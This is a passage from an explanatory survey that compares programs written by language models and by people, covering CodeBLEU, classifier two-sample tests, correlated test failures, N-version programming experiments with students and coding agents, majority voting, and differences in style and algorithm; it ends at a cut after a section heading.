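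The data-flow score compares where each variable gets its value. For each program, an arrow is drawn from one variable to another wherever the second takes its value from the first. The variables are then given standard names in order of appearance. The score is the share of the reference program's arrows that also appear in the other program. Ren and colleagues give the example of two functions for averaging an array that differ only in whether they return $x$ or $y$. Their BLEU score is 95.47 and their syntax score is 100, so only the data-flow score reflects the difference in what they return.

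In another of their examples, two short programs have a BLEU score of 75.43 and a weighted score of 74.91. They share 13 of 21 sub-trees, for a syntax score of 61.90, and two of three data-flow items, for a data-flow score of 66.67. Ren and colleagues recommend weighting these four scores by 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which would give a CodeBLEU score of about 66.5.

Ren and colleagues designed CodeBLEU to grade a program against a reference, not to measure how differently two people solve a problem. They checked it against quality ratings from ten human judges and found correlations of 0.970 to 0.979 on three tasks, but they calculated each correlation from the average scores of only three or four systems. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) adds that CodeBLEU's designers had compared it only with BLEU and exact-match accuracy. This evidence supports using CodeBLEU to rank systems by quality but doesn't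 show how large a difference in score would indicate a different approach to a problem.

The score also depends on which program serves as the reference, because the number of items in the reference is the denominator of the syntax and data-flow scores. If two programs differ greatly in length, swapping the reference can change their score. When neither program is a natural reference, researchers can calculate the score both ways and take the average. They should also compare only programs in the same language, as Nogueira and colleagues do, because keywords and other symbols differ between languages.

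### Sorting by algorithm

CodeBLEU can give a low score to two programs that use the same algorithm, for instance if one of them puts a step in a separate function. To compare the algorithms themselves, researchers can label each correct program with the approach it takes and compare how common each label is in the model and human programs. Whoever assigns the labels should not know which programs came from the model.

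For the counting problem, suppose that 70% of correct human programs use the formula and 30% use a loop, while 99% of correct model programs use the formula and 1% use a loop. The *total variation distance* summarises the gap as half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.70 - 0.99| + |0.30 - 0.01|\right) = 0.29.$$

A distance of 0 means the shares are identical, and 1 means the two groups have no approach in common. Using finer labels, such as separate ones for "loops upwards" and "loops downwards", could raise the distance but not lower it.

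The algorithm a program uses can also determine whether it counts as correct. In one of Nogueira and colleagues' problems, many programs repeated a step $K$ times when a fixed number of steps would have been enough, and they failed the tests with large inputs. A stricter time limit can therefore make all programs that use a slower algorithm count as wrong, so model and human programs need the same limit.

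### The classifier test

Researchers can also check whether a computer can learn to tell model programs from human ones. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes how to turn this into a statistical test for any two collections. To apply it to code, a researcher takes equal numbers of model and human programs, labels each with its source, shuffles them and sets some aside. The researcher uses the rest to train a classifier, a program that learns to assign labels from examples, and then measures how often it correctly identifies the source of the held-out programs.

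If the two sources are indistinguishable, the classifier can only guess, and its accuracy on $n$ held-out programs is approximately normal with mean $1/2$ and variance $1/(4n)$. With 200 programs, the standard deviation is about 3.5 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 56% would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

Accuracy close to 50% does not prove that the sources match, because the classifier may be too weak or the sample too small. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives a classifier with a true accuracy of 55% about a 41% chance of detecting a real difference with 200 held-out programs and 94% with 1,000. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) calls such tests unsuitable for small data sets because only the held-out part contributes to the result. It also mentions a permutation test as an alternative to the normal approximation. In one version, the researcher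 shuffles the source labels many times, retrains the classifier each time and checks how often it does as well as it did with the true labels.

The accuracy also gives a minimum size for the gap. No classifier's accuracy can exceed $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{d}{2}$, where $d$ is the total variation distance between the sources. An accuracy of 75% therefore implies a distance of at least 0.5, apart from sampling error. In the counting example, a classifier that saw only the algorithm could reach at most 64.5%.

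A classifier may, however, detect differences unrelated to how a program works. Zhang and colleagues prompt the model for clean, well-indented C++ with comments to explain complex logic. Contest participants receive no such request, so a classifier could do well from comments alone. This difference in instructions doesn't affect their comparison of test results, but it would spoil a classifier test on the same programs. Researchers can remove comments, standardise names and layout, and run the test again. If the accuracy falls to near 50%, the classifier was probably relying on presentation. If it stays high, they can examine which features the classifier uses and which programs it identifies most confidently, as Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest.

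The held-out programs should also come from problems that are not in the classifier's training set. A model may write nearly the same program several times for one problem, so a classifier trained on one copy can recognise the others without learning anything general about model code.

### Choosing comparable programs

A study might find that one model's wrong programs are more alike than the wrong programs people submitted to a contest. The researchers must rule out other explanations before concluding that models make less varied mistakes than people.

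Unequal sample sizes are the easiest source of error to rule out. They raise the number of distinct patterns found in the larger group and can make a classifier look better than it is. With 80 human programs and 20 model programs, a classifier that labels every program "human" is right 80% of the time.

The number of authors also matters. If twenty samples from one model are more alike than submissions from twenty people, that may be only because one author is more consistent than twenty. A fair comparison would set one model against one person, or many models against many people with one program from each. The one-person version is hard to carry out because people remember their earlier attempts, so several submissions by one participant are not independent. Each is usually a correction of the one before.

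Differences in skill can also produce a gap. Beginners and experts may make different mistakes, so comparing a strong model with average participants mixes the effect of being a model with the effect of being better at programming. Researchers can choose participants who solve about the same share of the problems as the model. They also need to match the problems. If the model fails only on hard problems while people also fail on easy ones, pooling all the wrong programs would compare mistakes on different tasks. A safer method is to calculate each measure separately for every problem, then average over the problems where both groups have enough programs.

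Zhang and colleagues do not report how many programs they drew from each model, the temperature they used or how skilled the participants were. The greater variety they found among human mistakes could therefore partly reflect more submissions, more authors or a wider range of skill.

Programs by two groups of people will differ somewhat by chance. To find out how much, researchers can split the human programs at random into two groups, keeping each person's programs together, and apply the same measure. Repeating the split many times gives a *noise floor*, the range of gaps to expect when both groups come from the same population. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the gap between model and human programs is larger than chance would usually produce. The groups must be the same size in both comparisons, so comparing 20 model programs with 20 human ones requires at least 40 human programs.

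Lopez-Paz and Oquab ran a check of this kind when they tested whether a classifier could tell conference papers on different subjects apart. They compared papers from the category "Bayes" with others from the same category. Their neural-network classifier wrongly reported a difference in 0.2% of those trials, while it detected the difference between "Bayes" and "Deep" papers every time.

Treating pairs of programs as separate observations can make a result look more certain than it is. Twenty programs form 190 pairs, but one unusual program affects nineteen of them. To estimate the uncertainty, researchers should resample whole problems or authors rather than individual pairs.

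The human programs should date from before coding assistants became common. Otherwise a model may have written some of the "human" code, and the study will underestimate the gap. Codex appeared in 2021, so earlier code is safest. The date of the submission matters more than the date of the contest, since people can practise on old problems years later. But a model may have seen human solutions to old problems in training, and reproducing them would make it seem more like people than it would on a new problem. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their problems, which come from a 2021 collection. Researchers could use old problems to get code that people wrote themselves and new ones to avoid memorised solutions, then check whether both give the same result.

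The tests should not come from any of the models being compared. If a model's tests missed its own mistakes, some of its wrong programs would pass every test and disappear from the failure matrix, so its mistakes would seem less varied than they are. Nogueira and colleagues generated test inputs with GPT-5-mini, which they excluded from the models they studied. They took the expected outputs from human-written reference solutions.

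Finally, the programming language, prompt and temperature should stay fixed. The language can affect which mistakes are possible. Whole numbers in Python have no 32-bit limit, so the overflow error in the counting problem can't occur there. A model that writes only Python would seem to avoid a mistake that people make in C++, even though the difference comes from the language. Nogueira and colleagues fixed the temperature at 0.6 and drew five programs from each model for every combination of language and prompt. A low temperature makes a model's programs more alike, so a study that used only a low setting could underestimate the variety of programs the model can write. Repeating the comparison at several temperatures would show how much of the gap depends on temperature.

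## Whether programs fail on the same tests: models, people and mixtures of models

Zhang and colleagues built failure matrices for AtCoder problems and found that most pairs of model programs had a cosine similarity above 0.8, with pairs from the same model even more similar. Human submissions had lower similarities and more distinct failure patterns. Both models and people produced more patterns on harder problems, and programs pooled from several models showed more patterns than programs from any one model.

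Both measures could exaggerate the difference. The models may look more uniform partly because their wrong programs failed fewer tests, and the human submissions and mixtures of models may look more varied partly because there were more of them.

Comparing one model with many people is also unfair. Comparing pairs from two different models with pairs from two different people is fairer, and the models still seem to have scored higher there. But three of the four main models, the two versions of Qwen2.5 and QwQ-32B, are related because they come from Alibaba's Qwen team. All four are also old now. The result is best treated as a plausible hypothesis, and later studies with newer models and better measures support parts of it.

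### Twenty-seven students and one specification

Long before language models existed, software engineers were interested in how much programmers' mistakes vary, because a safety technique called N-version programming depended on that variation. Separate programmers write N versions of a program from one specification, and the system uses the output that the majority of versions produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the technique to 1978. Interest in it has revived now that language models can write extra versions cheaply.

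Knight and Leveson describe a related proposal to test software by running two versions on many inputs and assuming that the output is right whenever they agree. This would have saved engineers from working out the expected outputs. The proposal assumes that two programmers rarely make the same mistake. Someone who trusts a model's program because it passes the model's own tests makes the same assumption about the program and the tests.

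Knight and Leveson told the 27 students not to discuss the work with each other, and gave them a specification that an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the main run of a million. A 28th program, already checked on several million tests, supplied the correct outputs for the main run. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests.

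Even so, three or more programs failed on 704 of the 1,255 tests that more than one program failed, and eight programs failed on two of those tests. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so habits picked up at one university probably don't explain the shared faults. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, they gave surprisingly similar answers.

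Programs that shared a mistake did not always fail on the same tests, so joint failures can understate how much programs have in common. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the students had to use a comparison function with limited precision, so some borderline cases came out wrong. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made two or more of them fail on the same test only eight times. Presumably the rest of each program's arithmetic determined which borderline cases went wrong.

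Knight and Leveson's tables also show that two of the 27 programs picked at random both failed on about 13 of the million tests, on average. Squaring the average failure rate, which assumes that programs fail independently, predicts about 0.5.

The experiment covered one problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to others. They claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it is useless.

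### What varying difficulty does to a vote

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already proposed a model in which the variance of difficulty across inputs adds to the joint failures that independence would predict. For the students' programs, that variance accounts for about 12.5 of the 13 joint failures per million tests. Programs that almost never fail can therefore still fail together more often than independence would predict, if their few failures fall on the same inputs.

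The same model shows when a majority vote helps. Suppose that a vote among three programs fails whenever at least two of them fail. On an input of difficulty $\theta$, this happens with probability

$$3\theta^2 - 2\theta^3.$$

When 10% of programs fail on an input, the vote fails 2.8% of the time, but when 60% fail, it fails 64.8% of the time. Voting therefore helps on inputs that most programs get right and hurts on inputs that most get wrong, and adding programs strengthens both effects. For the same reason, a misreading wins the vote when it affects most of a model's samples.

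Even when no input is that hard, assuming that programs fail independently can badly overstate the benefit of voting. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs, and at most 10% of programmers' programs fail on any one input. A vote among five programs fails about a hundred times less often than a single program, but it would fail more than 100,000 times less often if failures were independent. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, rather than the five that would be enough under independence.

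### When a person's program is a useful check on a model's

Littlewood and Miller extended this model in 1989 to programs from two different kinds of author. Let $\theta_M(x)$ be the chance that a randomly chosen model program fails on input $x$, and $\theta_H(x)$ the chance that a randomly chosen human program does. If the programs come from separate draws, one of each kind fails together with probability

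$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta_M\theta_H] = \mathbb{E}[\theta_M]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_H] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_M, \theta_H).$$

Covariance replaces variance here. It is positive if inputs that are hard for models also tend to be hard for people, and negative if people tend to succeed where models fail. Because variance can't be negative, two programs from the same kind of author fail together, on average, at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. A mixed pair can fail together less often than that.

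For an example, take the problem of counting the integers from $a$ to $b$ and suppose that half of the inputs contain negative numbers and the other half contain very large ones:

| Share of programs that fail | Negative numbers | Very large numbers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model programs | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Human programs | 10% | 50% | 30% |

Two programs from the same model fail together on 8% of inputs, because $(0.4^2 + 0)/2 = 0.08$. A model program and a human program fail together on only 2%. So when a model program is wrong, a second program from the same model is also wrong 40% of the time, while a human program is also wrong 10% of the time. Human programs are therefore the better check, even though they fail more often overall.

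If the human failure rates were the other way round, 50% on negative numbers and 10% on very large ones, people would still fail 30% of the time on average. But now a model program and a human program would both fail on 10% of inputs, so a second model program would be the better check. In general, a human program exposes more of the model's errors than a second model program exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_M\theta_H] < \mathbb{E}[\theta_M^2].$$

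Under this condition, an error counts as hidden whenever both programs fail. But two programs can fail on the same input and print different wrong answers, and comparing those answers reveals that at least one program is wrong.

A less accurate checker also raises more false alarms. With the rates in the table, the checker is wrong and the model program right on 28% of inputs when the checker is a human program, and on 12% when it is a second model program. Checking against the human program catches more errors but takes more time, because someone has to investigate each disagreement.

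Mixing authors carries a guarantee, though a limited one. The average of $(\theta_M - \theta_H)^2$ can't be negative, and rearranging it gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_M\theta_H] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}[\theta_M^2] + \mathbb{E}[\theta_H^2]\right).$$

A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the average of a model pair and a human pair. The two rates are equal only if each input is equally hard for the model and for people. The same holds for two different models, which is a reason to expect some benefit from mixing them. But a mixed pair may not beat two programs from the better author.

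Testing can change these rates. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. If people and models both fix their programs until they pass the same tests, the remaining mistakes are the ones those tests miss. To avoid this, Knight and Leveson gave each student's program a different set of 200 acceptance tests.

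### Coding agents on the students' problem

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile-defence experiment with coding agents in place of students. A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it edit files and run programs. The researchers used five agents and 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran those 48 on a million random inputs. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 never produced the required program, five crashed and four gave wrong outputs.

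There were 429 inputs on which more than one program failed, about 3.7 times the 115.36 expected if the programs had failed independently. The students' joint failures were about ten times the expected number, so the agents might seem closer to independence than the students were.

That comparison is misleading because one very poor agent program failed on 10,469 inputs. It would overlap by chance with so many other failures that it accounts for about three-quarters of the expected 115. Comparing average pairs gives the opposite impression:

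| | Students (Knight and Leveson) | Agents (Ron and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs with no failures | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million tests | 702 | 387 |
| Tests on which more than one program failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Joint failures of an average pair | 13 | 57 |
| Joint failures predicted by squaring the average failure rate | 0.5 | 0.15 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but two agent programs picked at random failed together about four times as often. (Ron and colleagues' account of the original experiment says that 24 student programs had failures, but Knight and Leveson's own table lists 21.)

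The figure of 57 relies on a reconstruction that fits all the published totals. Eighteen of the 48 agent programs fail on the same 419 inputs, and 16 of those programs fail on no others. Two further programs share ten other failures, which brings the number of joint failures to 429. The 18 include at least two programs in each language, so switching from Pascal to Rust did not reliably avoid the problem.

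Shared authorship may explain some of the difference between students and agents. Each student wrote one program, but each combination of agent and model could contribute one in every language, so the agents' 48 programs came from far fewer than 48 authors. The two experiments also used different random tests. The table is still a rare comparison of people and recent models working from the same specification, and it gives no sign that the models' mistakes were more varied than the students'.

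Majority voting reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 groups of three programs, and a group's majority vote failed on 130.99 inputs on average, compared with 387.44 for a single program. About 68% of the groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs.

Much of that improvement comes from outvoting the one poor program, which accounts for 56% of all the failures. Without that program, voting in groups of three would lower the average number of failures from about 173 to about 123. On the 419 inputs where 18 of the 48 programs fail, voting lowers the chance of failure only from 37.5% to about 31%, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts for inputs where a large minority of authors make the same mistake.

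Choosing the right agent would have worked better than voting. All 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the acceptance tests handled the million inputs without a failure. But Ron and colleagues knew this only because they had a reference solution to check against. All 48 programs had passed the same kind of acceptance test, so the acceptance results couldn't have shown which ones to trust.

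### The kinds of mistake people and models make

The agents' most common mistake was in checking whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius, one of the conditions in the specification. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 2, but the circle through all three has a radius of 2.5. If the given radius is 2.2, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

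Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That is convincing for some conditions, but the circle question has one clear meaning, so the error there looks like a mistake in geometry. Knight and Leveson attributed their students' shared faults to gaps in knowledge of geometry and numerical methods, and thought that none came from ambiguity in the specification.

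Both groups had trouble with angles. Some programs from Gemini 3.1 Pro measured an angle the long way round, so that 170 degrees became 190, and adjusted the threshold to match. As with the students' cosines, the two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but give different answers in borderline cases when the comparison has limited precision. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson later studied the students' faults in more detail in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990). According to Ron and colleagues, that work showed that a few types of fault, mostly in geometric calculations, caused most of the joint failures.

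Students and agents therefore struggled with some of the same parts of this problem, which suggests a positive covariance between their programs' failures. Measuring it would require running both sets of programs on the same inputs. If the covariance is large, a student's program would be a weaker check on an agent's than the difference between a person and a machine might suggest.

Surveys of model errors are harder to compare with human work. In *Unreliable in Practice*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) classified 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed. Seven models wrote the programs in C++, Java, C and Rust, and all seven made many elementary mistakes, such as using undeclared variables, leaving out imports and mixing up types. Rust accounted for 23,416 of the 52,669 programs that failed to compile, partly because its compiler is stricter.

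That survey contains no human programs, and adding contest submissions would not make the comparison fair. Most people compile a program before they submit it, and their editor often flags an undeclared variable as they type. The survey deliberately studied models' first attempts, written without such help. Any difference in these elementary mistakes might therefore come from the tools rather than from who wrote the code. A fair study would give both groups a compiler, or count the mistakes in people's code before they first compiled it.

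### Twelve models on 224 contest problems

The missile-defence experiments used a single specification, whereas Nogueira and colleagues used 224 contest problems. They sampled programs from twelve models, in five programming languages and with three kinds of prompt. The models included GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-OSS-120B, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2, but none of the largest systems available at the time. They left out problems that most programs solved and those that most programs failed badly, so the results describe problems of medium difficulty for these models.

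About 41% of the programs failed at least one of three basic tests, and the researchers discarded them. Another 40% passed every test. The failure patterns come from the remaining 19%, which passed the basic tests but failed others.

The score $Z$, which compares shared failures with chance, averaged +2.04 on ordinary tests and +3.39 on edge cases. Failures overlapped significantly more than expected by chance in about 66% of pairs on ordinary tests and about 72% on edge cases. Adjusted for the larger number of edge-case tests, the averages correspond to correlations of roughly 0.68 on ordinary tests and 0.77 on edge cases, a smaller difference than in the raw scores.

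Some of this overlap must come from tests that are hard for everyone. But on the same tests, pairs of programs from one model scored higher than pairs from different models, by 0.36 on ordinary tests and 0.78 on edge cases. For GPT-OSS on edge cases, the difference was 1.47. The measure corrects for how often each program fails, and these results support Zhang and colleagues' finding that programs from the same model fail alike.

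Changing the programming language made a smaller difference. Pairs of Python programs had an average score of 2.34, compared with 1.88 for pairs of one Python and one Java program. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Pairs from the same kind of prompt scored only 0.03 higher than pairs from different kinds, even though one of the prompts asked for unconventional or creative solutions.

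Programs from the same model were also more similar in structure. In C++, pairs from the same model had an average CodeBLEU score of 0.76, compared with 0.55 for pairs from different models. Using the same prompt raised similarity by only 0.02 to 0.03. But programs from different models still failed on the same tests far more often than chance would predict, so structural differences between two programs are weak evidence that they make different mistakes.

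Nogueira and colleagues then simulated majority votes. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. (These are not simple shares of the surviving programs, since only about 68% of those passed every test.) To judge the improvement, the researchers divided it by the improvement that independent failures would have allowed:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{\text{reliability with voting} - \text{average reliability of one program}}{\text{reliability if failures were independent} - \text{average reliability of one program}}.$$

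A value of 1 would mean that voting gained everything that independence promises.

| Programs in the vote | All combinations | All from one model | From at least two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Five | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Mixing models therefore recovers much more of the possible benefit than sampling one model repeatedly, but still less than half. The benefit depends heavily on which models are mixed. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures of any pair, and votes combining them reached 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. With Ministral-3-14b and Qwen2.5-Coder-7b, a vote among five programs was less reliable than the programs were on average.

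A mixture can also do worse than its best member. The most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, had a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone had 0.98. Mixing models is most useful when several are about equally good, or when nobody knows which one is best. If one model is clearly better, adding weaker ones can lower reliability even though it makes the failures more varied.

The researchers read faulty programs from 15 problems by hand. For one problem, programs had to work out how values on a grid were connected. The 34 partly correct programs showed 16 different failure patterns, but most of them had the same underlying fault of relying on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignoring where the values were. Eleven of the 34 came from Qwen2.5-Coder-7b. On another problem, where the common fault was a needlessly slow algorithm, four models wrote 209 of the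 254 programs that ran out of time.

The greater number of patterns that Zhang and colleagues found among contest participants might likewise come from fewer mistakes than it suggests.

### Whether stronger models share more errors

In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, the stronger models' failures were less correlated with those of other models. Weaker models often made the same simple mistakes, such as choosing a slow algorithm, which stronger models avoided. If this trend continued, failures within mixtures of better models would be closer to independent.

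Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the opposite trend outside programming, where more accurate models agreed more often on their errors. They used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This happened 60% of the time among 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on the other, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture also agreed more often, but the trend with accuracy remained after the researchers accounted for these connections.

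The two studies measure different things, so both results can be right. Nogueira and colleagues record which tests a program fails, but not whether two programs give the same wrong output. Kim and colleagues check whether two models give the same answer on questions that both get wrong. As models improve, the questions they still get wrong may increasingly be ones with an especially tempting wrong answer. Some may also be questions where the official answer is wrong and good models agree on the right one. Either would raise agreement among strong models even if they did not share more programming mistakes.

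Neither study settles what happens with the strongest current models on code. Most of the models tested in both are much weaker, and stronger models produce fewer failures to analyse. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, the agent Codex produced no failures, so the results don't show whether its mistakes resemble those of other agents. Finding out would require harder problems.

Kim and colleagues also show that shared errors can inflate a model's score. When they used one model as the judge, with its answers replacing the official ones, weaker models scored too high because an answer counted as correct if both models had made the same mistake. Models from the same company as the judge sometimes gained even more. Stronger models scored too low because the judge marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were wrong. Scores can be distorted in the same way when a model writes the expected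 outputs for tests of another model's code.

Forecasting allows a weak comparison between models and people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro cites earlier work that typically put the figure for human forecasters between 0.1 and 0.3. The human figure comes from different questions and conditions. Also, each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster, so errors can correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. Two forecasters who always guessed about 50%, with small, independent random variations, would have almost perfectly correlated errors.

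## How correct model programs differ in style, structure and algorithm

Correct model programs can differ from human ones in wording, quality and algorithm. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied differences in style. They started with 1,557 distinct model programs that had passed the tests, then read them and discarded 286 that did the task wrongly.

### Names, layout and library calls

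The study first appeared in 2024 and used five models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4 and CodeLlama-7B. Each model made ten attempts at 230 Python tasks from real open-source projects. Three annotators compared the remaining programs line by line with the projects' own code and sorted the differences into 24 types. Depending on the model, 66.2% to 90.1% of the programs differed from the human version in at least one way.

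Those figures can't show that models differ from people more than people differ from one another. Each task had only one human version, and a single difference, such as a missing blank line, was enough for a program to count as different. Two people's programs would often differ that much too. The researchers had two annotators rewrite the human code for 42 tasks, but they used the rewrites to check their list of types, not to measure how often people differ from each other.

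The most common difference, found in 54% to 73% of programs depending on the model, was in which existing functions the program called. In one task, the project's code checked the start of a file name with a function defined elsewhere in the project, while the models' code used one built into Python. The researchers suggest that the models may have lacked information about the project's function, in which case the difference would not reflect a habit. People also tended to build a list in a single expression, while models added items one at a time. Annotators judged the models' code at least as good as the human code in 89.5% of cases for readability, 76.5% for conciseness and 94.2% for handling errors and unusual inputs.

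Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, compared programs written by models from 2024 and 2025 with programs that people had submitted to Codeforces before 2020. The models tended to use longer names, fewer single-letter names, and more snake case, which joins words with underscores, as in "max_length". Other differences depended on the language. In C and C++, ten of the eleven models wrote code with fewer branches than people did, but in Python all eleven wrote code with more.

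The researchers also scored how similar the wording of model and human programs was, from 0 to 1. When a model saw only the problem, its average similarity to a human solution was between 0.21 and 0.32. When it saw the human solution first and had to revise it, the similarity rose to between 0.50 and 0.85. Much of the difference in wording is therefore a default that changes when the model sees an example. The programs only had to pass a syntax check, so some of the difference may come from incorrect programs.

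### Maintainability and reliability

Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, compared GPT-4o with human solutions to Python problems at introductory, interview and competition level. They used the model in three ways:

- with only the question
- with the question and sample human solutions to it
- after extra training on 240 questions and answers

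They then ran SonarQube, which checks code for likely defects without running it. It reports bugs, which may cause failures, and "code smells", which make code harder to maintain. It also grades each issue by severity and estimates how long it would take to fix.

Santa Molison and colleagues conclude that the model's code had fewer bugs. Human programs contained 83% to 95% of all the bugs SonarQube found, depending on the level. But these percentages are shares of the bugs in all four sets of programs combined, so a set with more programs would contribute more bugs even if its code were equally good. The model with extra training, for instance, wrote programs for only 480 questions.

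Human code did better in some respects on the hardest problems. About 12% of the code smells in human solutions to competition problems were "critical", the second-highest grade, compared with about 23% when GPT-4o saw only the question and 27% when it also saw human solutions. The average issue at that level would take an estimated 6.95 minutes to fix in human code. For the model's code, the estimate was 6.14 minutes with only the question, 7.33 with human solutions as well and 7.60 after extra training. These differences from human code are small, and only the one for the model with just the question was statistically significant.

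SonarQube's grades are also a poor guide to whether contest code works. One human solution received a "critical" warning for importing a whole library that it never used, which has no effect on its answer. When the researchers ran 15 programs from each set, all the human ones passed, but only 7 from the model with extra training did, even though that model had the cleanest code. The study therefore doesn't compare only correct programs, and some of the apparent difference in quality may come from model programs that leave out necessary work.

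### How many methods appear among correct programs

Differences in algorithm are more fundamental than differences in naming or tidiness, but they are harder to measure. In *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?*, Lee, Chon and colleagues (2025) used a language model to judge whether two programs took the same approach, then grouped the programs and counted the groups. In *DivAlgo*, the largest comparison with people, Jangra and Muresan (2026) took 1,000 contest problems for which they had found two contrasting human solutions, and asked 24 models for 50 C++ programs per problem. The models ranged from old ones such as CodeLlama to the recent Gemini-3.8-Flash.

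Their main measure is the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of program a set contains. It starts from a table of the similarity between every pair of programs, divided by the number of programs. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$ are the eigenvalues of that table, the score is

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right).$$

When the programs fall into completely separate groups, with identical programs inside each group, the eigenvalues are each group's share of the programs. In the counting example, the human programs split 70% to 30% between the formula and the loop, which gives a Vendi score of 1.84. The model programs split 99% to 1%, which gives 1.06. Both sets contain two methods, but the model's score is close to 1, the score of a set with only one method.

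Human solutions had an average score of 14.27, while the most varied model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, averaged 4.84, about a third as much. Sample size doesn't explain this result for a model that solves most problems. Larger samples tend to raise the score, and the models had 50 attempts while the typical problem had about 25 human solutions.

The human score does not mean that people used 14 algorithms per problem. Jangra and Muresan measured similarity with a small model they trained to imitate the judgements of larger ones. Given one pair of programs that the larger models judged similar and another they judged different, it ranks the two pairs correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It may still respond to style. If 25 programs all used the same algorithm, but differences in style kept every pair's similarity at 0.5, they would score about 9.2.

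Problems had an average of 176 correct C++ submissions, and the human pool contains about 25 of them. The comparison is fair only if those 25 are typical, and they may not be, because the researchers searched for human programs that were very different from each other when building the benchmark. They also used problems that people are known to solve by different methods, so the gap between human and model programs is probably smaller on ordinary problems.

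The number of authors doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. A pool of programs from all 24 models scored 6.69, higher than any single model but still well below the human score. The more popular of the two contrasting human methods also tended to be more common among the models' programs, with a correlation of about 0.70. The models seem to share a tendency toward the usual method, so adding more models brings in fewer new methods than adding more people does.

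### Whether the other methods are missing or just rare

Jangra and Muresan also checked whether ten programs from a model included both contrasting human methods. A language model labelled the approach, technique and data structures in each program. The table below gives the percentage of problems on which programs from Gemma-4-31B, an openly available Google model, matched both human solutions. The last column gives the same figure for ten other human programs.

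| How the two human solutions differ | Ordinary sampling | Asked for something new each time | Given the labels of both solutions | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall approach | 28.2% | 60.8% | 46.6% | 70.0% |
| Technique only | 21.8% | 37.9% | 40.9% | 59.0% |
| Data structure only | 10.0% | 23.3% | 15.5% | 79.6% |

Asking the model for a solution unlike the previous ones more than doubled its coverage of overall approaches, bringing it close to the human figure. Many methods that had seemed missing were therefore only rare in its output. The same request also worked best on the Vendi score, bringing Gemma-4-31B to 70.5% of the human score when 25 correct programs from each side were compared on the 412 problems where both had that many.

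The exception is data structures, which are ways of organising information in memory, such as lists or trees. The gap there was large however the researchers prompted the model. A model asked for a different solution may change its overall approach but keep its usual data structures.

The model was also less likely to use rare methods when asked for them. For each problem, the researchers identified which of the two human approaches the model used by default. When the prompt described the default, the model used it 93.8% of the time. Describing the other approach raised its share from 15.4% to only 34.7%.

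Irrelevant details in a prompt can also change which algorithm a model uses. Jangra and Muresan describe a 2026 experiment on 11 tasks in which team names, project codenames and colour themes substantially changed which family of algorithms the models used. Naming the algorithm in the prompt prevented this most reliably. A study that uses a single prompt may therefore underestimate the range of algorithms a model would use for different users.

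### What temperature changes

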